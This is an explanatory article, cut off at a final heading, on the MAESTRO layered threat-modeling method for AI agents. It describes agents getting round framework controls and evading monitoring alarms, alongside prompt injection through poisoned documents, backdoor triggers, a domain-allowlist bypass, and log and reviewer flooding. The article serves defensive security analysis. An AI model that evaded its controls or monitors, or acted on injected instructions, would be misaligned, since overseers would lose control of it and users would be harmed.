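# MAESTRO: the Cloud Security Alliance's layered threat modeling for AI agents

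## Threat modeling, AI agents and how MAESTRO came about

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a method for finding security threats in systems that use AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often over many steps. Ken Huang, who writes and consults on AI security, published the method on 6 February 2025 on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body. To use it, an analyst sorts the parts of an agent system into seven layers, from the language model up to the other agents and users that the system interacts with, and lists the threats in each layer. The analyst then considers how a failure in one layer could cause harm in another. In June 2026 the Alliance released a ten-layer version for open peer review.

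### Threat modeling and its usual tools

Threat modeling means working out, before an attack, what could go wrong in a system, how, and what to do about it. The security specialist Adam Shostack popularized four questions for this, listed in the newsletter Resilient Cyber: what the team is building, how it might fail or be attacked, how the team will respond, and whether the work was thorough enough. People outside security can ask these questions too, which helps because a system's programmers usually know best how it works.

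To answer the first question, analysts commonly draw a data-flow diagram. It shows outsiders (people or other systems), processes that act on data, stores that hold it, and the flows between them. A simple diagram of an online shop has a customer with a browser, a web server, an order database and a card company. The analyst then marks every trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. One boundary lies between the browser and the server, because anyone can make a browser send anything.

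STRIDE, a list of six threat types, helps with the second question. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from a security-testing firm. At the shop's browser boundary the six types look like this:

- Spoofing: a stranger logs in as a customer.
- Tampering: a buyer changes the price in the order form before sending it.
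- Repudiation: a buyer denies having placed an order, and the shop has no record to prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: one customer reads another's address.
- Denial of service: a flood of requests keeps real customers out.
- Elevation of privilege: an ordinary customer obtains an administrator's powers.

Each entry suggests a countermeasure. For the altered price, the server can look up the price itself and ignore the one the browser sent. The team decides which countermeasures are worth the money and effort, and reviews the list again when the system changes.

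Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call this routine of components, boundaries and STRIDE traditional. They say it works well for ordinary software because the boundaries are well understood and mostly stay where the designers put them. For example, the gateway checks the login, and the code cleans the input before it reaches the database query.

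### The parts of an agent

Leath and Huang's example agent is a chat assistant with five tools. It can run commands on its machine, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications to outside services. It also stores and indexes its conversations so it can look up related passages later.

Suppose a shop puts such an assistant in charge of order enquiries, and a customer asks where a parcel is. The agent's program first assembles one long text containing the shop's standing instructions, passages that a search has pulled from the shop's documents and earlier conversations, descriptions of the available tools, and the customer's question. Engineers call the search step retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model, which the shop probably rents from another company, then continues the text. If it outputs a request for a tool, such as a database query, the program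 runs the query, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another request.

All this runs on a host machine, usually in the cloud, that holds the passwords and keys the tools need. Logs record what the model produced and which tools ran. Without them, nobody could work out why the agent refunded an order twice. The shop's agent may also deal with other agents. If the courier runs one that answers questions about deliveries, for example, the shop's agent would act on replies from a program that the shop neither wrote nor controls.

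The traditional routine has difficulty with the loop. Leath and Huang point out that a single message may lead the agent to read a file, run a command, query the database and send the results to an outside address. Each of those actions crosses a different trust boundary, and a probabilistic model determines which crossings happen. A designer can draw every crossing that the tools permit, but the drawing won't show which ones a given message will trigger, and whoever writes the message has some influence over that.

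This influence is called prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. It is possible because the shop's instructions, the retrieved passages and the customer's question all reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably distinguishes instructions from information. In *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, Huang (2026) gives an example in which the attacker and victim never have contact. An attacker contributes a document to a shared knowledge base. Most of it is ordinary and passes review, but one passage contains instructions that take effect only for certain questions. When a user asks such a question, perhaps weeks later, the search retrieves the document, the model treats the passage as an instruction, and the agent does something nobody authorized.

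The attacker here needs only permission to add a document and doesn't have to exploit a programming error. Leath and Huang compare prompt injection to running hostile code on someone's computer, except that the code is plain language and the interpreter is a model with the system's privileges. They add that an agent with long-term memory can store the hostile text and act on it again in later conversations.

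Two protocols extend what an agent can reach. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an agent to find and call tools and data sources. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and its descriptions of them become part of the text the model receives. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. One agent sends a task with an identifier, and the other streams back progress updates or returns the finished work (Huang and Habler, 2025, *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*).

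### From one man's proposal to an industry framework

MAESTRO started from Huang's seven-layer reference architecture for agents, a general diagram of the parts that agent systems have in common. In his blog post *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (6 February 2025), he listed threats to each layer, added a class of threats that cross layers, and gave a six-step procedure. He called it a proposed framework and asked readers to try it and contribute to it. He signed the post as chief executive of DistributedApps.ai, a fellow of the Alliance, and co-chair of its AI safety working groups. His company sells training and consulting on generative AI security, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's profile page *Ken Huang*.

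The Alliance publishes security guidance and catalogues of controls, the safeguards that an organization can put in place and an auditor can check. Its AI Controls Matrix extends the approach of its older Cloud Controls Matrix to AI, as a Cloud Security Alliance press release of 2026 explains. The Alliance has lately turned much of its attention to agents. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Alliance announced it had become a CVE Numbering Authority, which may assign the standard public identifiers for software vulnerabilities. On the same day, it announced a new catastrophic risk annex to its AI assurance program.

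OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its ranked lists of the most serious risks in web software. Its GenAI Security Project does similar work for language models and agents. Neither OWASP nor the Alliance makes law, so companies follow their documents by choice or because a customer or auditor asks them to.

OWASP was using MAESTRO within three months of Huang's post. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), dated 23 April, takes OWASP's existing catalogue of threats to agents and applies it to systems in which several agents work together. TrustThink's catalogue entry for the guide (2025) describes it as combining OWASP's catalogue with MAESTRO's layers and illustrating the combination with case studies. OWASP's catalogue names the threats, and MAESTRO's layers show where to look for them. A freely licensed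 playbook based on the OWASP guide, whose first page is *Overview*, also treats the layers as a complement to OWASP's catalogue, not a replacement for it.

Since then, *Overview* has named both the Alliance and OWASP as the method's source, while the playbook's *License* page credits the Alliance with the original. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists MAESTRO as the architectural part of OWASP's suite of five linked documents on agent security, alongside a threat catalogue, a set of controls, a top-ten list and a mapping to regulations. Huang is also a core contributor to OWASP's top-ten list for language-model applications, so support from the two bodies counts for less than two independent endorsements would.

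The Alliance's adoption of MAESTRO first appears in Huang's own writing. In February 2026 he and Leath wrote that the Alliance was revising it in response to user feedback, and by early June Huang was calling it the Alliance's framework. The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) on 22 June. It expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains that match the Alliance's reference architecture for agents. The release carries an open peer review tag, so the ten layers may still change.

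Teams seem to have been slow to adopt MAESTRO. Most of those Leath and Huang describe had read about it, agreed with it, and gone back to the code scanners they already used. This is their impression. They give no count and have a tool to promote, but the account goes against their interest in showing the method as a success.

### Huang's case against the older methods

Resilient Cyber, whose writer calls Huang a friend, expects complaints about yet another framework and concedes that the need for one is debatable. Huang spends most of the first half of his post arguing for a new method. He goes through six existing ones and finds each useful but incomplete for agents.

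| Method | How it works | What Huang finds missing for agents |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six general threat types | Attacks on machine learning; unpredictable behavior; several agents interacting |
| PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) | Seven stages, from business objectives through attack modeling to risk and impact | Specific guidance on AI weaknesses; also heavy on time and staff |
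| LINDDUN | Seven types of privacy threat, such as linking records or identifying a person | Security threats other than privacy; most effects of an agent's autonomy |
| OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation) | Three phases that look at risk to a whole organization | Technical detail about agents |
| Trike | A model of who may do what to which assets, set against a model of the implementation | Weaknesses inside the agent, such as poisoned data |
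| VAST (Visual, Agile, and Simple Threat Modeling) | Process-flow diagrams and automation within everyday development | Depth enough for complex interactions and for software that behaves differently from run to run |

Huang still sees a use for these methods. He suggests starting with STRIDE and adding AI-specific categories. He calls LINDDUN essential for privacy, as long as the analyst pairs it with something broader, and values PASTA for its attention to the attacker's motives and to business impact. He presents MAESTRO as an extension of the categories of STRIDE, PASTA and LINDDUN. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol*, an April 2025 paper that applies MAESTRO to A2A, repeats that description.

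Huang then sorts the gaps in older methods into four groups, the first of which is autonomy. An agent chooses its own actions, so analysts have trouble predicting what it will do, and older methods give them little help. These methods also tend to overlook the possibility that an agent's goal differs from what its owners intended. His example is a stock-trading agent that maximizes losses instead of gains after someone corrupts it.

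Huang names machine learning attacks that have no counterpart in ordinary software. In data poisoning, an attacker adds false examples to a model's training data so that, for example, a self-driving car misidentifies stop signs. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training untouched and alters the input, for instance by putting stickers on the sign. In model extraction, an attacker steals a commercial model by sending it enough queries to build a copy from the answers. Huang adds that models can behave unpredictably when they receive odd or malformed input, even without an attacker.

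His third group concerns interaction between agents. Agents might collude, for example to manipulate prices in a market, or compete for resources in a way that causes harm no one intended. *Overview* describes further risks in multi-agent systems. When several agents contribute to a decision, investigators may be unable to tell which one supplied which step of the reasoning. Each agent may hold its own keys and accounts, and the damage from one agent's stolen credentials can spread to other agents that trust it. An attacker who can influence the order of events may also exploit agents that share data.

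The last group concerns the system as a whole. Huang includes the opacity of complex models because this makes it harder to find the cause of an incident or audit an agent for compliance. He also includes the supply chain. Builders usually get an agent's model, software libraries and much of its data from elsewhere, and Huang wants a threat model to cover tampered pre-trained models, flaws in machine-learning libraries, and training data of unrecorded origin.

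Other security writers agree that agents are hard to model with the older methods, but they give different reasons. Huang points mainly to threats missing from the older lists. Leath and Huang, writing a year later, point to boundaries that shift while the agent runs. Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, says the older methods assume that software is predictable and has clear boundaries. Bishop Fox criticizes STRIDE itself the least. It says the six threat types still apply, but the assumption that each part of a system has a fixed role does not. An agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once, so an analyst is unsure which symbol to draw for it on the data-flow diagram. The firm expects teams to use STRIDE and MAESTRO together, and advises them to treat an agent as a possible insider threat, like an employee with access to the company's systems.

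## The seven layers and the threats listed under each

In his February 2025 post, Huang describes each MAESTRO layer in a sentence or two and lists the threats to look for there. He names 50 in all: 13 in the top layer, L7, seven in L6, and six in each of the other five. Most entries name an attack and its effect without explaining how the attack works. A month later, *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang, 2025) went through the layers again for a single product and, for many threats, added the weakness that makes the attack possible, the attacker's way in, a risk rating and countermeasures.

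### L1: Foundation models

L1 is the model at the core of an agent, usually a large language model. Some organizations host the model themselves. *AAGATE* (2025), a paper on a governance platform for agents, puts a local server in this layer. The server runs Ollama, a program for hosting models, with a model from DeepSeek or an open one from OpenAI. Other organizations rent access from the company that trained the model. One agent may use several models. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes up to three in a browsing agent, which operates websites for its user: a language model that decides what to click, an image model that reads screenshots, and an embedding model that turns text into numbers so that a program can search it by meaning.

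Huang lists six threats to the foundation model layer, which are adversarial examples, model stealing, backdoors, membership inference, training data poisoning, and reprogramming. Adversarial examples and model stealing are also called evasion and extraction attacks, the names Huang used when criticizing older threat modeling methods.

An attacker with access to the training process can plant a backdoor by adding examples that pair an unusual phrase, the trigger, with a harmful response. The trained model behaves normally in tests, because no tester types the phrase, and misbehaves when the attacker puts the phrase in a prompt. Huang rates this as unlikely but potentially very damaging. He advises customers to test with many odd inputs, but this is a weak defense because the attacker can choose almost any phrase.

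In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident on text they were trained on than on new text, so the attacker can submit a patient's notes, for example, and compare the model's confidence with its confidence on similar notes. If it is clearly more confident on the patient's notes, that suggests the person was a patient at the hospital that supplied the data. In reprogramming, an attacker diverts a model to a harmful task, such as getting a shop's assistant to write fraudulent emails.

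A company that rents its model can do little about most of these threats. Huang says that L1 threats to a rented model target the provider, which controls the training and its data. The customer can filter inputs, check outputs, and limit how many requests each person may send.

### L2: Data operations

L2 covers the data an agent uses and the systems that process and store it. Many agents keep their documents in a vector store, a database that holds each passage with the numbers an embedding model produced for it. RAG searches usually run against a vector store, such as Pinecone, Weaviate, Chroma or pgvector. The layer's contents vary with the agent's job. For a browsing agent, Mudryi and colleagues include the pages it has loaded, its screenshots and its cookies. For an agent that monitors a computer network, *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) includes the pipelines that collect and filter performance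 statistics.

The threats listed under L2 are data poisoning, data theft, model inversion or extraction, denial of service against the data systems, data tampering, and compromised RAG pipelines. Some of these overlap with L1. Huang defines data poisoning in both layers as corrupting training data, and he lists extracting the model through queries in both. He separates the two kinds of poisoning better in his March analysis, where the attacker corrupts what the model learns in L1 and what the agent looks up in L2.

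Suppose an attacker gets into a shop's stored refund policy and changes the limit from 30 days to 300. When a customer asks about a late return, the search finds the altered passage and the model approves the refund. The model is unchanged and will answer correctly again as soon as someone restores the file. Poisoned training data is harder to undo because its effect stays in the model.

Huang's countermeasures include strict access controls, older copies to fall back on, and checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. A checksum would catch the altered refund policy, because the file would no longer match its fingerprint, but it would miss a document that was already malicious when a contributor uploaded it. The March list also includes inaccurate or outdated data, which can cause problems without an attacker. For example, an agent may quote last year's prices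 because nobody updated the file.

### L3: Agent frameworks

L3 is the software that turns a model into an agent by running the loop of model calls and tool calls. Builders often start from a framework such as LangChain or CrewAI. *MAESTRO Layers*, a page of the playbook based on OWASP's guide, also places MCP servers, tool definitions and the agent's standing instructions in L3.

Huang lists compromised framework components, backdoors in the framework, attacks on input validation, supply chain attacks, denial of service, and framework evasion. Only framework evasion requires an agent, specifically one designed to get around the framework's own controls. For instance, if the framework forbids deleting files through the file tool, the agent might delete them by running a command instead.

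A supply chain attack compromises an agent without changing its model. *Threat Taxonomy*, another page of the playbook, describes one version in which the attacker publishes a software package whose name matches or nearly matches that of a private package the builder uses. The builder's installation software fetches the wrong package, and the attacker's code runs inside the agent's program, where it can read the keys that the tools need or change a tool call after the model has produced it.

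Prompt injection is not among the 50 threats. It comes up only later in the February post, as an example of what can go wrong with a chatbot that accepts almost any input. The omission is surprising because Mudryi and colleagues call it the most pervasive way to attack browsing agents in practice. In March, Huang put it in L3, though other analysts place it elsewhere. His March list for L3 also includes tool misuse, unauthorized access to tools, manipulation of a stored conversation, and excessive use of resources. Excessive use of resources can happen without an attack. An ambiguous request may make the model call the same tool repeatedly, which runs up a bill because the provider charges for the processing. The program around the model can prevent this by detecting and stopping the loop.

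### L4: Deployment and infrastructure

L4 is the infrastructure the agent runs on, either in the cloud or on its owner's machines. Many agents run in containers, which package a program with what it needs to run. A system such as Kubernetes starts, stops and connects the containers. Teams often describe their servers and permissions in scripts, and a tool such as Terraform or CloudFormation creates what the scripts describe.

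All six threats here are older than AI agents: compromised container images (the templates from which containers start), attacks on Kubernetes and similar systems, tampering with infrastructure scripts, denial of service, hijacking of computing power, and lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one machine to reach others. Someone who can edit a Terraform script might give the agent's account more permissions, which would take effect at the next deployment. If an administrator then corrects the account by hand, the following deployment restores the extra permissions because they are still in the script.

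Huang's descriptions of these threats mostly use standard wording with AI named as the target, and they leave out how much an agent can add to the damage. An intruder who takes over an agent's container also gets its keys, and with them access to every tool the agent can use. *Securing Agentic AI* describes an agent-specific form of overload, in which an attacker floods the logs that a monitoring agent reads until they exhaust its capacity for tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. The servers may keep running while the agent can no longer process the logs it is supposed to monitor.

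### L5: Evaluation and observability

L5 contains the logs, dashboards, alerts for unusual behavior, and tests used to monitor and evaluate agents. *MAESTRO Layers* also counts the interfaces people use to review an agent's decisions as part of L5.

Three of the six threats hide misconduct from the people monitoring the agent. An attacker may feed false records into the monitoring system, which Huang calls poisoning observability data. An attacker may also put malicious code in the monitoring tool, so that it leaves out certain events or copies its data to an outsider. Or the records may be accurate but the agent avoids setting off an alarm, for example by moving money in amounts just under the limit that triggers one.

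Attackers can also tamper with evaluation by biasing the test cases, which can make a bad agent look good or, as Huang noted in March, a safe agent look malicious. They can prevent testing by overloading the test systems. The remaining threat, data leakage through observability, usually comes from carelessness. For example, a shop that logs whole conversations for debugging also logs any addresses and passwords that customers type, and anyone with access to the dashboard can read them.

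The playbook adds threats that depend on the limits of human attention. *Threat Taxonomy* describes an attacker who, instead of deleting a log entry, buries it under so many legitimate-looking ones that nobody investigates it. An agent can also send reviewers so many decisions that they approve them without reading them.

### L6: Security and compliance, the vertical layer

L6 covers security controls, which every other layer needs, so Huang calls it a vertical layer that cuts through the rest. A login check, for example, may belong at the model's interface (L1), the database (L2), the tools (L3), the host (L4), the logs (L5) and the connections to outside agents (L7). An analyst has to ask who may do what, and which rules apply, at each layer. The Cloud Security Alliance's ten-layer draft has cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity.

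From the name, a reader would expect the L6 threats to be stolen passwords, excessive permissions and breaches of the law. The February list is narrower. Huang adds to his description that the layer assumes AI agents also serve as security tools, and all seven threats concern those agents. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide which logins to block. The seven threats could then look like this:

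- Data poisoning: An attacker makes weeks of harmless logins from an unusual place, and the agent learns to treat them as normal.
- Evasion: The attacker leaves the agent's data alone and disguises a single login so that it looks routine.
- Compromise: The attacker takes control of the agent and uses it to switch off other defenses.
- Regulatory non-compliance: The agent collects personal data that privacy law does not allow the bank to collect.
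- Bias: The agent protects some systems less well than others because of a skew in its training.
- Lack of explainability: After a break-in, nobody can work out why the agent let the login through.
- Model extraction: The attacker copies the agent's model and tries attacks on the copy until one gets past it.

Nothing on this list applies to a company without AI security tools, so such a company might wrongly conclude that it has no L6 threats. Among the threats listed under the other layers, the closest to stolen credentials is an L7 entry on attacks against agents' identity and authorization.

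Later users of MAESTRO, including Huang, have read L6 more broadly. The L6 threats he listed in March were stolen API keys, ways around rate limits, and violations of privacy or other laws, with no mention of security agents. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol*, which he co-wrote, defines the layer as the controls and compliance measures that protect the whole system. *MAESTRO Layers* names identity management, storage of secrets, and regulations such as Europe's GDPR privacy law. This broader reading is more useful because every agent has credentials and permissions, but few have security agents protecting them.

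Mudryi and colleagues found a serious flaw in a control of this kind. Browser Use, an open-source browsing agent, lets its owner restrict it to a list of approved domains. Before opening a page, the program extracts the domain from the address, cuts off everything after the first colon, and compares the rest with the list. But a web address can include a username and password, separated by a colon, before the real destination. An attacker can use an approved domain as the username, followed by any password and the real destination. The program then allows the visit, and the browser goes to the real destination, which could be a service inside the company's own network.

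The researchers scored the flaw, CVE-2025-47241, at 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Their table of components puts lists of permitted domains in L6. The flaw is an ordinary mistake in reading addresses and involves no AI security agent, so a team using the February list for L6 would have had no reason to look for it.

### L7: Agent ecosystem

L7 covers the users, outside services and other agents that an agent interacts with, as well as the registries that advertise agents. Huang describes it as a marketplace, and five of its 13 threats concern how agents are rated, listed, discovered, priced and described.

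A registry is a directory that lists agents' addresses and abilities. If an attacker changes the courier's address in a registry, a shop's agent will send its customers' details to the attacker and act on whatever comes back, even though the shop's own software is intact and working as intended. An attacker can also rig the discovery mechanism so that a malicious agent comes up first, post false reviews, or exploit the way an agent charges for its work. The fifth market threat, an inaccurate description of what an agent can do, may be an honest mistake. A courier might advertise that its agent can redirect parcels when it can only track them, and the shop's agent would then promise customers redirections that the courier's agent cannot make.

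Three more threats concern identity. Malicious agents may pose as legitimate services, and attackers may impersonate a particular agent or break the mechanism that establishes who an agent is and what it is allowed to do.

Tool misuse and goal manipulation don't change the agent's identity or permissions. A customer who persuades a shop's agent to issue an undeserved refund has misused a tool the agent is allowed to use. Goal manipulation changes what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, an attacker might shift its aim from settling complaints to closing them as fast as possible, which would affect many later decisions.

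The last three threats are weak points in the code that connects agents to other systems, flaws specific to agents made for one industry or business function, and repudiation. Huang describes repudiation as agents denying their own actions. In practice, nobody can trace an action back to the agent that took it.

Huang gave collusion and harmful competition between agents as reasons for needing a new method, but neither is among the 13 threats. Both appear in his March analysis, whose L7 list is entirely about interaction: malicious dealings between agents, collusion, exploitation of competitors, the spread of false information, and unplanned unsafe behavior. The two lists hardly overlap, so an analyst whose agents work with one another would want both.

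L7 also matters for an agent that works alone. *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, another page of the playbook, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent whose L7 contains its connections to the company's accounting software and email. The analyst can leave out collusion and attacks on messages between agents, but should look harder at L1, because no second agent checks the model's output and an invented figure can go directly into the accounts.

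### How much of the list is specific to AI

Many of the 50 threats would fit in a threat list for any online service. The table sorts them by whether they could exist in a system with no model and no agent.

| Layer | Threats that need a model or agent | Threats also found in ordinary systems |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 6 (all) | 0 |
| L2 | 3 (data poisoning, model inversion or extraction, compromised RAG) | 3 (theft, tampering, denial of service) |
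| L3 | 1 (framework evasion) | 5 |
| L4 | 0 | 6 (all) |
| L5 | 2 (manipulated evaluation, agents that evade detection) | 4 |
| L6 | 7 (all, because they concern AI security tools) | 0 |
| L7 | 2 (tool misuse, goal manipulation) | 11 |
| Total | 21 | 29 |

The exact numbers depend on judgment. Malware also evades detection, so a stricter reader would move that threat to the right-hand column. Fake reviews and tampered directories affect app stores as much as agent marketplaces, but a more generous reader might count agent impersonation as new, since one agent may have to recognize another without a person watching. Neither change would move the total far from about 20.

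There is a good case for keeping the ordinary threats. An attacker who can take over the host doesn't need to fool the model, and people who come to agents from machine learning may never have secured a server. Listing these threats helps an experienced cloud security team less, because the team will already check for everything in L4 and will see denial of service four times, once in each layer from L2 to L5, with only the target changed.

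The playbook's list is longer. *Threat Taxonomy* starts from OWASP's 15 threats to agents, continues the numbering up to 47, and then adds 12 more that it describes as inadequately covered by the others. One of the 12 exploits the limit on how much text a model can attend to. The attacker supplies so much material that the agent's standing instructions lose their influence, even though no single passage looks like a command. Another exploits the delay between an agent's permission check and its action, so the agent goes ahead even though the permission has changed. The playbook assigns 11 of these 12 to more than one layer, whereas Huang puts each of his 50 in only one.

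### One product in seven layers

Huang's March analysis applies the layers to OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for building agents. The developer's program sends a request containing text, settings and a list of tools. The model can then search the web, search files or request calls to functions the developer wrote, and can do several of these within one request, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*. Huang assigns the parts of the interface to the layers as follows.

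| Layer | What Huang placed there | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The model, `temperature`, `seed` and other output settings | Choosing the model and how random its output is |
| L2 | Input files, file search, the prompt | Supplying information to the model |
| L3 | The interface itself, `tools`, `tool_choice`, `previous_response_id` and others | Offering tools, limiting the choice among them, continuing an earlier conversation |
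| L4 | `service_tier`; the rest is out of the customer's view | Choosing a class of processing |
| L5 | Usage figures, error messages, request identifiers | Tracking what happened |
| L6 | Login, rate limits, the `user` field, a separate moderation service, OpenAI's internal security | Controlling access and abuse |
| L7 | `metadata` | Attaching labels to a request |

Huang concludes that the product sits mainly in L3 and interacts directly with L1, L2, L5 and L6. The exercise is most useful for showing who can fix each problem. Defending the servers in L4 is almost entirely OpenAI's job, and the customer can only watch the status page, retry failed requests and have a fallback ready. The customer is responsible for the tools in L3. When the model requests a refund, the customer's program should check the amount before running the function. If only one function makes sense at that point,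 the program can use `tool_choice` to require it.

A few of the placements are of little use to an analyst. Metadata is a set of labels a developer can attach for later searching, and has no particular connection with other agents. Settings such as `temperature` affect how the model behaves but are not components an attacker could break into. Huang describes the analysis as theoretical, and he rated the likelihood and impact of the threats without testing them.

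The mapping no longer matches the product in every detail. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for requests, does not list six of the settings in Huang's table, including `seed` and `response_format`. Some may never have belonged to the Responses API. OpenAI treats `response_format` as a feature of its older Chat Completions interface, and the Responses API uses a different setting instead. OpenAI is also phasing out the `user` field, and developers can now request moderation within the same call.

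More important for the threat model, the tools now include MCP servers and ready-made connections to services such as Google Drive. Huang considered L7 only indirectly relevant to the Responses API, but when an agent uses these connections, outside services are part of the request itself.

To resist prompt injection, Huang suggests writing firm rules into the agent's instructions. But when a program continues a conversation with `previous_response_id`, OpenAI currently does not carry over the earlier instructions. If a developer sends the rules only with the first request, the agent will not have them from the second request on.

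### What the layers hide from one another

Huang says that each layer serves a purpose "while abstracting complexity from the layers above it", which means that people working at one layer can use the layers below without knowing how they work inside. With the Responses API, for example, a developer sends text to a model and gets text back without needing to know about the model's internal numbers or the machines that run it. This also lets the developer replace one model with another by changing a line or two of code.

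The claim fits some of the layers badly. Models and databases run on infrastructure, so infrastructure should be below them, but Huang puts it above them at L4. The monitoring in L5 has to cover the other layers, and L6 applies to all of them. Hiding complexity can also hide faults. For example, a customer who cannot see how a provider trained its model cannot inspect it for a backdoor.

Unpredictable behavior in a lower layer also reaches the layers above. Mudryi and colleagues trace a malicious string from a web page (L2) into the model (L1). The model's output then leads the agent's software (L3) to make harmful tool calls, which a browser (L4) carries out.

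Layers in computer networking come closer to Huang's description, because published standards define what each layer requires and provides. When a browser requests a page, TCP splits the request into numbered pieces and resends any that go missing. IP carries the pieces from network to network, and Wi-Fi or a cable moves them over each local stretch. An engineer can therefore replace the Wi-Fi with a cable without changing the browser. The separation is still imperfect, because TCP has traditionally treated lost pieces as a sign of congestion and slowed down, even when the cause was Wi-Fi interference.

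Huang's post doesn't specify such interfaces, so his layers work more like headings for sorting parts and threats. L1 passes text to L3, and that text could be an answer, a tool request or an attacker's instruction that the model has repeated. Developers can require a fixed output format, which ensures that a refund request contains an amount, but the amount may still be wrong.

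## Deciding which layer a component or threat belongs to

MAESTRO's layers work as headings, so an analyst has to decide which one each part of a system goes under. A rented model obviously goes in L1 and a cloud server in L4. Other parts do several jobs, and the published MAESTRO documents put the same part in different layers, sometimes within a single document.

### Components that fit several layers

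Suppose a courier runs an MCP server that lets a shop's agent track parcels. The model reads the descriptions of the server's tools, which the playbook based on OWASP's guide puts in L3. The machine the server runs on belongs in L4. *Templates*, the playbook's collection of blank forms, uses an MCP server as its example of a component that analysts should enter in both layers. The server is also an outside service to the shop, since the courier runs it. *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* puts MCP connections and the services behind them in L7, but puts weaknesses in the servers in L3.

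Listing the server under three layers is sensible because each leads to a different check. The analyst asks in L3 whether a tool description could contain instructions to the model, in L4 who can log in to the machine, and in L7 what happens if the courier changes the tool after the shop has approved it. The L7 check would matter much less if the shop ran the server itself, so the right layers depend partly on who operates a component.

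The playbook doesn't apply this approach consistently. Its step-by-step instructions, in *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, have analysts assign each component to its "primary" layer and then note any that span several, but give no rule for choosing the primary layer. An analyst in a hurry would put the tracking server in L3, where the same page lists MCP servers, and might never consider the machine it runs on.

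An agent's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, raises a similar problem. *MAESTRO Layers* puts prompt templates in L2 and system prompts in L3, but a program often produces the system prompt by filling in a template, so one text file can belong to both layers. The split is still useful if the template sits in a database that many employees can edit. L2 then covers who may edit the template, and L3 covers what the finished instructions let the agent do.

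Memory is harder to place. Huang's February description of L2 mentions databases, vector stores and RAG pipelines but not an agent's memory of earlier conversations. A month later he put manipulation of a stored conversation in L3. The playbook's checklist puts poisoning of shared memory in L2, and *MAESTRO Layers* adds L1 if the memory is later used to train the model. When another agent plants the false memory through an A2A message, *Threat Taxonomy* tags the threat L2 and L7.

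Choosing between L2 and L3 is easier when the analyst considers the data store separately from the code that uses it. Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that a manager has approved refunds on her account without receipts. The agent saves this as a note, finds the note a month later, and pays the refund. The database stored the note correctly, so the fault is in the L3 code, which saved a customer's claim as if it were a fact. If an intruder had edited the note in the database, the fault would be in L2. Both cases lead to the same wrong refund, but encrypting the database or restricting access to it would help only with the second.

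When a system has several agents, the layer also depends on which agent's point of view the analyst takes. *MAESTRO Layers* puts other AI agents in L7. If the shop has one agent for enquiries and another for refunds, each is in L7 from the other's point of view, and each has its own tools and instructions in L3. Bishop Fox similarly says that an agent may be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially malicious outsider for another. Drawing a separate seven-layer map for each agent avoids the ambiguity, but the team then lists any shared servers and logs more than once.

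### Threats that fit several layers

The documents differ more in how they assign threats to layers than in how they assign components. The table compares the layers given for four threats in Huang's February 2025 post, the playbook, and Huang's June 2026 article on designing agents.

| Threat | Huang, February 2025 | Playbook | Huang, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | In no layer's list | L1 | L1 and L3, when it changes what the agent is trying to do |
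| Tool misuse | L7 | L3 | L3 and L7, when tools combine to give the agent excess power |
| Goal manipulation | L7 | L3 and cross-layer | L1 and L3, when prompt injection causes it |
| Reviewers overloaded with approvals | Not listed | L5 | L6 and L7 |

Prompt injection can plausibly belong to several layers because the hostile text can pass through stored data (L2), the model (L1) and the program that carries out the tool call (L3). ai-blackteam's *CSA MAESTRO*, a documentation page for a tool that tests AI systems by attacking them, tags prompt injection according to its route. It tags ordinary prompt injection as L1 and L3, and injection through retrieved data as L1 and L2.

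The playbook's L1 tag for prompt injection could also lead an analyst working through the checklist to record one attack twice, under different names and in different layers. *Threat Taxonomy* lists prompt injection as a sign of another threat, "intent breaking and goal manipulation", which *MAESTRO Layers* puts in L3. The playbook has analysts remove duplicates at the end, but this pair would be easy to miss.

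The February post places tool misuse and goal manipulation in L7, which is odd for an agent that works alone. When Huang describes common agent arrangements later in the post, the only threat he lists for a single independent agent is goal manipulation. His countermeasures, validating inputs and limiting access to the agent's internal parameters, have nothing to do with a marketplace of agents. A team that skipped L7 because it had only one agent would miss the threat he considers typical of its system.

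An analyst could still argue for L7, because manipulation often comes from a user or another agent, both of which are in L7. The L7 tag would then record where the attack comes from, while the playbook's L3 tag would record where the agent's software should have stopped it, so the analyst could accept both.

Huang gave each threat a single layer in February 2025 but seems to have since moved toward multiple tags. His June 2026 article lists eleven threats under autonomy and identity. Eight have two layer tags, two have one, and he marks the other as cross-layer. The extra tags record more of what happens in an attack, but they don't show what each layer contributes.

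### Three things a layer tag can record

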